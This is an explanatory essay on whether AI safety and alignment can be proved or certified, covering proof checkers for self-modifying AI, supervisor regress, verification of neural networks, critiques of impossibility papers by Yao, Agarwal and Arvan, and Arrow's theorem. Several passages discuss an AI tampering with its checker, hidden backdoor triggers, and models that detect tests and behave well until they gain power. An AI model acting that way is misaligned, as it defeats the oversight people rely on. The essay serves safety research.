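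Gumbau accepts that his theorem may not apply if an AI can only make changes from a small fixed set, although this reduces the AI's capacity to improve. He also discusses proof-carrying code, which requires the AI to attach a proof of safety before it acts. For self-modification, this means a change takes effect only if a checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the original version is safe and every accepted change comes with a valid proof, all later versions are safe too, so nobody has to predict which changes the AI will propose. However, the checker also rejects some safe changes because the AI can't find a proof or the proof is too long.

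Gumbau objects that this halts the AI at every step and still gives no general guarantee. The delay may be a serious drawback, especially if competitors don't accept the same delay. But a sound checker doesn't need to approve every safe change, and an AI whose changes must pass such a checker could keep changing its behavior forever. That contradicts his claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

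Checking is more complicated if the AI itself has to vouch for its successors' proofs. Martin Löb proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove. An AI that reasons within one such system therefore can't use it to justify a general trust in a successor that uses the same system. Pentera, a security company, credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) with this "Löbian obstacle" and calls it one of the main reasons self-modifying AI is mathematically delicate. The obstacle doesn't arise if the checker stays outside the AI and never changes. People then trust the checker's axioms, much as mathematicians do, and the AI only supplies proofs. But the AI must not be able to tamper with the checker or the computer it runs on, so the definition of "safe" has to cover that too.

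### Who checks the checker?

Gumbau argues that using another AI to do the checking leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the AI it audits will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all must itself be a general, self-modifying AI and so needs its own supervisor. In Theorem 8, he concludes that no finite tower of supervisors yields an unconditional guarantee. He directs this argument at scalable oversight, which is research on how weaker or comparable systems can oversee stronger ones.

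The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself in ways that can destroy its own reliability, but developers don't have to build supervisors that way. Gumbau defines weak supervisors as checkers that see only how the AI behaves on a limited set of inputs. An AI can behave well on those inputs and badly on others, so the argument applies to testing. It doesn't apply to a proof checker, which reads the program and a proof instead of observing behaviour. For example, a proof checker can confirm, without running the program, that a program which returns x + x gives an even number for every whole number x.

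A proof checker can also be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes the checker as a small, verified piece of code that rejects invalid proofs even if a language model makes up nonsense. The clearest example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's model Claude proved in November 2026. According to *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026), the proof has 17.4 million lines, and six checkers accepted it. The 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false therefore runs forever. None of those checkers could have found the proof. A tower of supervisors can thus end in a fixed program small enough for people to inspect.

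The checker confirms only the statement it is given. Novaknown also reports that OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files with its mathematics papers in October 2026, and that about 38 did not state the theorem the paper claimed. In mathematics, the intended theorem is usually clear, so a person who reads both the file and the paper can catch the mismatch. With AI safety, people may not agree on the intended statement or know how to write it down.

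### Gödel's theorem and one safety claim

Some impossibility arguments use Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem instead of the halting problem. According to the theorem, if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, then some arithmetical sentence can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Gumbau infers that whatever theory people use to reason about a general AI, there will be safe systems whose safety they can't prove.

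Gumbau's argument for this conclusion contains a mistake. He says designers must choose between first-order logic, which he says is too weak and "does not contain PA", and second-order logic, which can also refer to all sets of objects but has no complete set of proof rules. PA is Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. Elsewhere Gumbau uses "PA" for the whole numbers themselves, with addition and multiplication, and no first-order theory describes that structure and no other. But designers can still reason in Peano arithmetic or a stronger first-order theory, so they don't face this choice. The conclusion about incompleteness still holds because Gödel's theorem applies directly to Peano arithmetic.

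The theorem guarantees that some unprovable sentence exists, but not that "this AI never copies itself to another computer" is one.

The theorem does not apply to many safety claims. One example is the claim that a system gives no forbidden output within a fixed number of steps on any input up to a fixed length. A finite calculation settles this, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation. The claim therefore has either a proof or a refutation, though the proof or refutation may be too long for anyone to write down.

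Other claims have no time limit, such as the claim that a system will never perform a certain forbidden act. If the system did perform it, the record of its run up to that point would refute the claim. So if the claim can be neither proved nor refuted, the system never performs the act. Developers would then have a safe system that they couldn't certify, but they could look for a different design that does have a proof.

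In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw the broader conclusion from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. They presume that general intelligence requires such expressiveness. Even if both points are right, a system can be unpredictable in one respect and provably safe in another, as HaltHarm is when its harmful step is removed.

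### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that allows the AI to answer "don't know". They define three properties:

- An AI is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people trust the AI if they assume that it is accurate.
- The AI reasons at human level if, for every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving that problem too.

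Their theorem is that no AI has all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, the AI, called A, always finishes and is asked whether programs always stop. Let G be the kind of program that defeats halting checkers. It runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A answers that G always stops, and otherwise stops. An accurate A can't answer that G always stops, because G would then loop forever. So G does stop. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this by the same argument, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

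This also applies to finite machines. For any time limit of T steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not halt within the limit. An accurate, trusted AI has to answer "don't know" about that program unless the AI itself runs for almost T steps. They also extend the theorem to whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

The result depends heavily on its definition of human-level reasoning, a standard that some people would also fail. Suppose Alice never answers falsely but may say "don't know", and Bob asks her, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to say "don't know". Bob trusts her, so he can work out that the correct answer is "no". Bob can solve a problem that Alice can't, but few people would conclude that she reasons below human level. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that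 human reasoning is superior. They describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted AI could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

In software verification terms, such an AI is a sound but incomplete verifier. Its blind spots are also specific to it. Panigrahy and Sharan note that developers could train a second AI to give the right answer about G, although another program would then defeat the second AI. The theorem would matter in practice if developers asked an AI to certify a system that consults the same AI and may act against its verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such self-referential calls may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

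### What people have verified

Researchers have proved important properties of real software, though the early proofs took enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the project took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

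AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs large numbers of random inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

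Claude's proofs cover all inputs up to a size limit, whereas OSS-Fuzz only tests a sample of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs and to inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many for any computer to try. A proof can cover them together if the program has enough structure, which is the practical answer to the worry about the number of states.

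However, the proofs establish only that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a particular processor and operating system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes stating what a program should do and modelling its surroundings. "Acts as its users intend" is much harder to state precisely than "doesn't crash".

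### Proofs about language models

Neural networks lack the structure that lets people prove things about ordinary programs, because nobody wrote them line by line with a purpose for each part. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. *BlockCert* (2025) issues certificates for parts of a language model, but explicitly doesn't claim a formal guarantee for all possible inputs to a real one.

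Researchers have, however, proved narrower things about real language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate limits on how likely the response to a given prompt is to pass a given check. The program explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most probable branches. It applies the check to each complete response and adds up the probabilities.

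Suppose the responses that pass have a total probability of 0.90, those that fail have 0.04, and the program hasn't yet explored the remaining 0.06. The probability of passing must then lie between 0.90 and 0.96. The program has therefore proved that the prompt is risky if the developer requires at least 0.99, or safe if the developer requires only 0.85. Stopping the program earlier can widen the range, but the range will still contain the true probability.

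Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They checked for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, their method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples responses. They also drew prompts at random from a collection of adversarial ones and concluded with 95 percent confidence that, for every model and every check, at least 42 percent of the collection was risky. So the most striking proofs about language models so far show bad behaviour. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also offers formal limits on the probability of harmful outputs, and notes that some risk remains even after alignment training.

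These theorems apply to real models, so it is possible to prove some things about such systems. But each certificate covers one prompt, or gives a statistical estimate for a collection of prompts. Nobody appears to have proved, for all prompts, that a capable language model follows its users' intentions or avoids harming people. A developer can guarantee a simpler property, such as never outputting a certain word, by adding a filter, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters. Their own guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check, because harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

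## Do the cost of proof and the limits of testing make alignment impossible to certify?

Limiting an AI's memory and running time makes questions about its behaviour decidable, but computing the answers could still take longer than the age of the universe. Several papers argue that nobody can certify alignment, either because proofs take too much computation or because no finite set of tests can rule out a rare disaster. These arguments are harder to dismiss than arguments based on the halting problem, because they start from results that hold for real neural networks.

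### How hard checking can be

A neural network is a series of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If someone finds an input on which the network violates the property, anyone can quickly confirm the violation, but no known method of finding such inputs is fast in every case. A method that was would yield fast methods for all other NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

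The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to make every clause true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. For "not c", 1 − c replaces c. A network can compute one such expression for each of the n clauses and add up the results. A few extra nodes force the inputs to be close to 0 or 1. The output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to check that the output always stays below n would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

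Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which components called attention heads let each position in a text draw on other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified transformer whose heads each pick out a single position. They asked how hard it is to decide whether some input makes such a transformer answer "yes", which could stand for a harmful response. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the problem's size. No method can solve it quickly in every case, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved belief about NP-complete problems.

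However, the proof relies on extremely long inputs. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct fairly small transformers that accept only inputs recording every step of an enormous count. The shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which for n = 10 is about 10³⁰⁸. Real language models read a limited number of tokens at a time. Checking whether a bad input exists within a practical length limit is no harder than an NP-complete problem, because running the model once is enough to confirm a bad input. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may therefore be easier to check.

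### Easy members of a hard class

These hardness results concern a checker that must be fast on every network in a class. They don't imply that most of those networks are hard to check, or that the one a developer wants to use is. For example, if all the weights in a ReLU network are positive or zero, raising an input never lowers the output. When every input lies between 0 and 1, we can therefore find the largest possible output by setting all the inputs to 1 and running the network once, however many nodes it has.

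Useful networks are rarely so simple, but some can still be checked. Katz and colleagues tried their checker on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. Since a node either passes its number on or outputs 0, a crude checker might have to go through 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their method considers a node's two cases separately only when necessary, and for many nodes it never is. They proved, for example, that one network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof covers all of the infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed within certain ranges.

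Checkers now handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

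Most of the properties in the competition are modest. A typical one is that a network gives a picture the same label after small changes to its pixels. The picture-classifying transformers in one benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with billions in large language models. Eight of the 13 checking programs gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

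Developers can also train a network to be easier to check, though this lowers its performance somewhat. In one of the competition's examples, a network trained this way labels 83.5 percent of a standard set of small pictures correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. For 66 percent of the pictures, a checker can prove that the label is right and that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel's brightness alters it. For another 6.6 percent, the checker ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The NP-completeness theorem doesn't determine how much performance must be lost, or whether the loss would be acceptable for a more capable system.

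### Are safe systems vanishingly rare?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that AI alignment is not just expensive to verify but founded on a logical contradiction. The argument has five "pillars of impossibility":

1. Geometric: safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so training cannot find them.
2. Computational: checking that a system is safe is coNP-complete.
3. Statistical: learning to avoid a rare disaster takes more examples of it than anyone can collect.
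4. Information-theoretic: the rules of safe behaviour contain more information than a network can store.
5. Dynamic: training that makes a system more capable tends to make it less safe.

Yao argues from an "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but to train a system to be safe, they would need examples that cover every rule, which they can't produce without the list. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could train a network to recognise cats, yet networks do learn such tasks from incomplete examples, although they make mistakes. The paradox is therefore some reason to doubt that training can make a system perfectly safe, but not that it can make one very reliable.

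Yao makes the geometric claim that, among all settings of a ReLU network's weights, the robustly safe ones have measure zero. This means they take up no volume in the space of possible weights, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

This is false, as a very small network shows. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the output be ReLU(wx + b), and call the network safe if the output stays below 1. Whenever w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.8, so the network is safe by a margin of at least 0.2. These settings fill a square of area 0.16. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights of any safe network can push its safety margin below the required minimum. That is plausible for a network whose margin is exactly the minimum, but not for one whose margin is well above it.

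Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 percent) had less than a 1 percent chance of causing harm. Random sampling would almost certainly never hit a set of measure zero. Yao offers a further theorem to extend the claim to systems with a small error rate, but its proof depends on the set of acceptable systems shrinking when the standard is relaxed. The set grows instead, because every system with an error rate below 0.1 percent also has one below 1 percent.

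Even when a set does have measure zero, its members can be easy to find. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a small network whose output always equals its input. It computes a·ReLU(bx) + c·ReLU(dx), which is exactly x when a = b = 1 and c = d = −1. The weights that work have measure zero, because ab and cd must both equal exactly 1 (if b is positive and d negative), but they are easy to write down. If the output may be wrong by 1 percent, the weights that work fill a positive volume. Computers also store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the settings they can store, which include the weights of every network ever trained, are finite in number and have measure zero.

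Yao also argues that if only one of the possible functions on m bits is safe, a randomly chosen function has a 1 in 2^(2ᵐ) chance of being safe. For m = 10, that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The same argument would rule out correct sorting programs, which students write in their first term. Three different numbers can be arranged in 6 ways, and a program can turn each arrangement into any of the 6, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible functions. Only one always sorts the numbers. For ten numbers, the proportion is about 1 in 10^23,800,000.

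Developers succeed because they don't choose programs at random. Yao's calculations assume both that a system must match one exact function and that developers search blindly. Yao estimates that finding a safe network with a million parameters by random sampling would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts. Networks that can translate French are also extremely rare among random settings, but training finds them by repeatedly adjusting the weights in a direction that reduces errors. Yao also has a theorem that the training path from the starting weights will almost certainly miss the safe set, but it takes as axioms that the safe set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets. A path can reach a thin set if something steers it there, as when a marble released in a bowl settles at the single lowest point.

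Yao's computational argument is the mirror image of the result by Katz and colleagues. Yao turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, which shows that some policies are hard to check. Yao adds that someone could hide a trap in a system behind a secret cryptographic key, so that finding it would require breaking the encryption. In Yao's construction, however, about half of all inputs set off the trap, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million tries. A trap with a very rare trigger would be much more dangerous, and a hostile designer might be able to build one.

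The information-theoretic and dynamic arguments are closer to conjectures. Yao doesn't estimate how much information the rules of safe behaviour contain or how much a network can store. An AI could also look up a law that it hasn't memorised, or decline to act when unsure. The dynamic argument is that capability comes from smoothing over exceptions, while safety depends on respecting them. The two may conflict in some kinds of training, but greater capability can also improve safety, for example when a system gets better at understanding what people have asked it not to do.

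Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI with bad aims would look for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want a system that is safe on every input. But NP-completeness and coNP-completeness rule out only a checker that is fast on every system, and Yao's argument doesn't show that developers need one. They can demand a proof that covers all inputs to one system, and refuse to use systems for which they can't find a proof. They may then have to give up useful systems, and nobody knows how many.

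Later in the paper, Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists ways forward, including building systems that are safe by construction.

### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the more limited claim that no verifier can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (approving every aligned one) and tractable (running in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size) all at once. Any two of these are possible together.

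Agarwal proves this "trilemma" in two ways. The first proof uses computational complexity. A sound and complete verifier would have to solve an NP-hard problem (one at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for ReLU networks, and an undecidable one for systems that can run any program. The second proof uses the limits of evidence. A tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system could behave identically on all of them, so a sound verifier would have to reject both.

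The paper limits these results to alignment over open-ended or unbounded sets of inputs. They don't apply if alignment means only passing a fixed set of tests. Agarwal also notes that deployed language models can't run arbitrary programs in the strict sense, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. Only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Like the result from Katz and colleagues, it leaves open whether a particular system is easy to check.

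Agarwal illustrates the proof from limited evidence with a simple system that has one parameter, θ, and takes a number x between 0 and 1 as input. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so that it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06. A verifier that never tries an input in that range can't tell them apart.

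But a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs, and this verifier is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, including its parameters, but the proof assumes that the verifier has access only to the outputs for the inputs it tries. The example therefore shows that the result depends on this unlisted assumption.

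Even a verifier that sees only outputs can give the right verdict for every θ except 0.05 by testing one input, x = 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is less than 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, θ is at least 0.05, so the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. No finite number of further tests can rule out a slightly larger θ, so a sound verifier must reject a system with θ = 0.05 and is therefore incomplete. If "aligned" meant that θ was less than 0.05, this one test would settle every case.

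A further result by Agarwal seems to rule this out, but it applies to a verifier that doesn't know what standard the system has to meet. For any n inputs the verifier tries, there is an interval of aligned systems, at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, that it wrongly rejects. The proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its inputs, in the middle of the widest gap between them. A verifier that knew the boundary in advance would test there. People may well not know the standard for advanced AI, but their main problem would then be to specify it.

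Agarwal also reports an experiment on a real network with two inputs and 32 ReLU nodes. It aimed to certify that the network's output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each node from the ranges of the nodes before it. For example, if x and y both lie between 0.5 and 1, then 2x − y lies between 0 and 1.5. The method certified up to 49 percent of the region and was inconclusive from 64 percent upwards. Agarwal takes this to confirm the trilemma.

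But interval bound propagation reads the network's weights and covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The proof from limited evidence assumes that a fast verifier can't do this, so it doesn't explain why the method stopped at 49 percent. A simpler explanation is that the calculated ranges are too wide. The method would put x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, although the answer is always 0. More thorough verifiers, including the winner of the 2026 competition, calculate tighter bounds and split the problem into smaller cases. Katz and colleagues had checked networks with 300 ReLU nodes nine years earlier.

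### What tests can miss

The limits are severe when an examiner sees only inputs and outputs. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) states this restriction explicitly and proves a stronger result. The paper studies threshold circuits, networks of gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of the gate's inputs reaches a certain value.

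If a circuit computes the right answer for every string of n bits, an engineer can pick any one of those strings and add a single gate that detects it and makes the output wrong. There are 2ⁿ strings, so there are 2ⁿ altered circuits, each wrong on a different string. One test can expose only one of them. If the examiner can't rule out the extra gate in some other way, proving the circuit correct takes all 2ⁿ tests. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a simplified transformer with one extra attention head and a slightly wider internal representation.

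Accepting a fixed percentage of errors makes the number of tests manageable again. But 1 percent of all possible inputs may still be an enormous number, and a disaster could be among them. The same difficulty appears in ordinary statistics. If a system passes n independent tests drawn from the situations it will meet in use, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion decisions would take about three billion tests without a failure. Yao points out that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would reach a billion in 11.6 days. This is the sound part of Yao's statistical pillar, but it applies only when tests are the only evidence. People can avoid some disasters they have never seen by working out in advance how those disasters would happen.

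Training can produce hidden errors without anyone planting them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise whether a proposed sum of two numbers is correct, with 150 models for each of three number lengths. The models passed extensive checks before a final test on unseen pairs of numbers. In that test, 1 of the 8-bit models made errors, as did 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models. The faulty models usually made only a few errors. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models were wrong on the same input, so exposing them all would have taken ten well-chosen tests. Random testing would have taken 3,010,601 tests, about 96 percent of the whole test set, to have a 95 percent chance of finding all ten.

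Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also built a correct circuit for the same task from two gates, along with faulty versions that have a third. An engineer who can see the wiring will notice the extra gate immediately, but an examiner who can only run tests may need exponentially many. In a trained transformer, though, a fault need not be in a separate, identifiable part.

### Misaligned functions that fit the evidence

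The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that looking inside a network doesn't help to certify alignment. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, summarises Arvan's earlier proof in the journal *AI & Society*. It compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both functions fit all the same observations until that moment. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Arvan concludes that however many tests a model passes, infinitely many misaligned functions will still fit the results.

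This is a form of the problem of induction, the question of how past observations can justify beliefs about the future. The paper in *AI & Society* draws on a version by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Likewise, all the evidence that a bridge can carry lorries also fits the hypothesis that it can carry them only until next Tuesday.

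If this reasoning proves that nobody can reliably align an AI, it also proves that nobody can reliably build a bridge. It even undermines Arvan's own proposal to control AI as societies control people, through policing and incentives, because the evidence that deterrence works also fits the hypothesis that it will later stop working.

The number of misaligned functions doesn't determine how likely they are. Infinitely many hypotheses can have a total probability of 1 percent, for example if the first has a probability of 0.5 percent and each later one is half as likely as the one before. Infinitely many aligned functions also fit the tests, as Arvan acknowledges. To estimate the danger, researchers need to know which functions training tends to produce.

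Arvan's better argument is that an AI differs from an emerald or a bridge because it may have a reason to behave well during tests. A system that reasons strategically and has aims its developers would reject might hide them until it has enough power. Training might plausibly produce a system that follows the rule "behave well until I have power", whereas "grue" is an artificial hypothesis. Arvan says that language models can already tell when people are testing them, and that they deceive people and hide their abilities. This is a serious reason to distrust good behaviour in tests, but it is an empirical claim about particular systems and doesn't follow from the proof. Further evidence can support or weaken it.

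### Evidence from inside the system

For a trained network, the weights determine the output for every input, or the probability of each output if the system makes random choices. Two different functions may fit the same test results, but only one fits a given set of weights. Researchers who have the weights therefore have enough information to specify the function the model computes, but they lack a practical way to work out what it does in situations nobody has tried.

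Arvan replies that researchers also study the inside of a model in only a tiny fraction of the possible situations. This is true of most current work, but a proof doesn't have to go through situations one at a time. Arvan illustrates the difficulty with the huge number of possible chess games, but in all of them a bishop that starts on a white square stays on white squares, because a diagonal move never changes the colour of the square. The proofs by Katz and colleagues use the structure of a network in a similar way to cover infinitely many inputs.

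Evidence from inside a model can also be useful even when it falls short of a proof. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that methods such as activation patching can reveal causes of failures, including deceptive reasoning, that behavioural tests may miss. In activation patching, researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. If a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, researchers might find the internal signal for that recognition, remove it, and see what the model does instead. The paper also says that such methods are hard to apply to large models, that their findings are uncertain, and that the concepts a model has learned may not match human ones.

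Knowing how a model was trained can make some hypotheses about it more likely than others. For example, a model is less likely to develop a trigger that depends on the date if tracking the date didn't help it in training. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that the training process may rule out many of the faulty systems in their theorem, but leave the question open. In their experiment, nearly a third of the 12-bit models had errors that earlier checks had missed, which gives some reason for caution.

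Defenders of the impossibility thesis are right that developers cannot certify alignment today. There is still no formal specification of "acts as its users intend" for a verifier to check, and the verifiers that do well in competitions handle much smaller networks and much simpler properties. Agarwal makes a related point about statistical testing: to know how often an evaluation approves a misaligned model, developers would have to compare its results with the truth about alignment, and they have only substitutes, such as scores from a reward model. Being able to read θ in a one-parameter system is little help to a developer whose model has billions of parameters and who has no agreed threshold.

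Agarwal's practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on the trilemma, is that developers who claim a system is safe should state which inputs the claim covers, what error rate it allows and which specification they used. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but notes that it came from an internal set of test prompts and puts no limit on how the model behaves with other prompts.

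## Does Arrow's theorem show that no AI can be aligned with many people?

Millions of people use the same AI systems, and they disagree about what these systems should do. To align one system with all of them, developers need a way to combine their preferences into a single target. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) argues that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", based on two theorems about collective decisions, one by the economist Kenneth Arrow and the other by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

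### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, which he published in 1950, is about rules that combine several people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The people could be voters ranking candidates, or annotators ranking a chatbot's possible answers. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, no rule meets all of these conditions:

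1. Finitely many people take part.
2. There are at least three options.
3. The rule learns how each person ranks the options, but not how strong anyone's preferences are.
4. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
5. The result is always a full ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
6. Unanimity (also called Pareto optimality): if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
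7. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
8. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference for any x over any y always puts x above y in the collective ranking.

Mishra illustrates the problem using three possible outputs of an AI. Suppose 30 percent of people rank them 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. In a majority vote on each pair, 1 beats 2 with 55 percent of the vote, 2 beats 3 with 75 percent, and 3 beats 1 with 70 percent. This cycle breaks condition 5. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in the eighteenth century.

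Another rule, the Borda count, gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. For every 100 people, answer 1 gets 85 points, answer 2 gets 120 and answer 3 gets 95. The collective ranking is 2, 3, 1, with no cycle, but the rule breaks independence. Suppose the 45 percent move answer 3 to the bottom, so that they rank the answers 2, 1, 3. Nobody has changed how they rank 1 against 2, but the scores are now 130, 120 and 50, so answer 1 beats answer 2.

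A proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one answer above another whenever all members of the group do. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. Split any decisive group with at least two members into parts A and B. Let the members of A rank the answers 1, 2, 3, those of B rank them 2, 3, 1, and everyone else rank them 3, 1, 2. All of A and B prefer 2 to 3, so the collective ranking puts 2 above 3. If it also puts 1 above 3, it matches a preference that only A holds. If it doesn't, then 3 is at least level with 1, so 2 must be above 1, which only B prefers.

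Either way, one part of the group, A or B, has overruled everybody else on one pair of answers. By independence, it would do so whatever people thought of the remaining answer. A few more similar steps show that it can overrule everybody else on every pair, so it is decisive by itself. In a finite population, repeated splitting must end with a decisive group of one person, a dictator.

### Giving up one premise at a time

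All eight premises are necessary. For each, there is a witness, a rule that meets the other seven:

| Premise given up | Witness |
|---|---|
| Finitely many people | Fishburn's rule for infinite populations |
| Three or more options | Majority vote between two options |
| Rankings only | Adding up utilities that can be compared between people |
| Every combination of rankings | Majority vote among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences |
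| A full ranking | Majority vote on each pair |
| Unanimity | The same fixed ranking every time, whatever people want |
| Independence | The Borda count |
| No dictator | One chosen person's ranking |

Nobody would want a fixed ranking or a dictator, and an infinite population doesn't help in practice. Peter Fishburn proved that an infinite population can have a rule without a dictator, because splitting the deciding group never has to end at a single person. But *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) describes an infinite society in which any such rule could be used to solve the halting problem, so no computer could carry it out.

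Relaxing the demand for a full ranking also gains little. A modest relaxation requires strict preferences to be transitive but not ties, so x can tie with y and y with z while x still beats z. Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules this adds are oligarchies, in which the collective ranking puts x above y if every oligarch does, and never goes against any oligarch's strict preference. If everybody is an oligarch, any disagreement about two options produces a tie, so all three of Mishra's answers tie.

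Single-peaked preferences are more useful. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite, liking other options less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences about how long a chatbot's answers should be may well follow this pattern, since hardly anyone would rank both short and long answers above medium ones. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting gives a full ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top.

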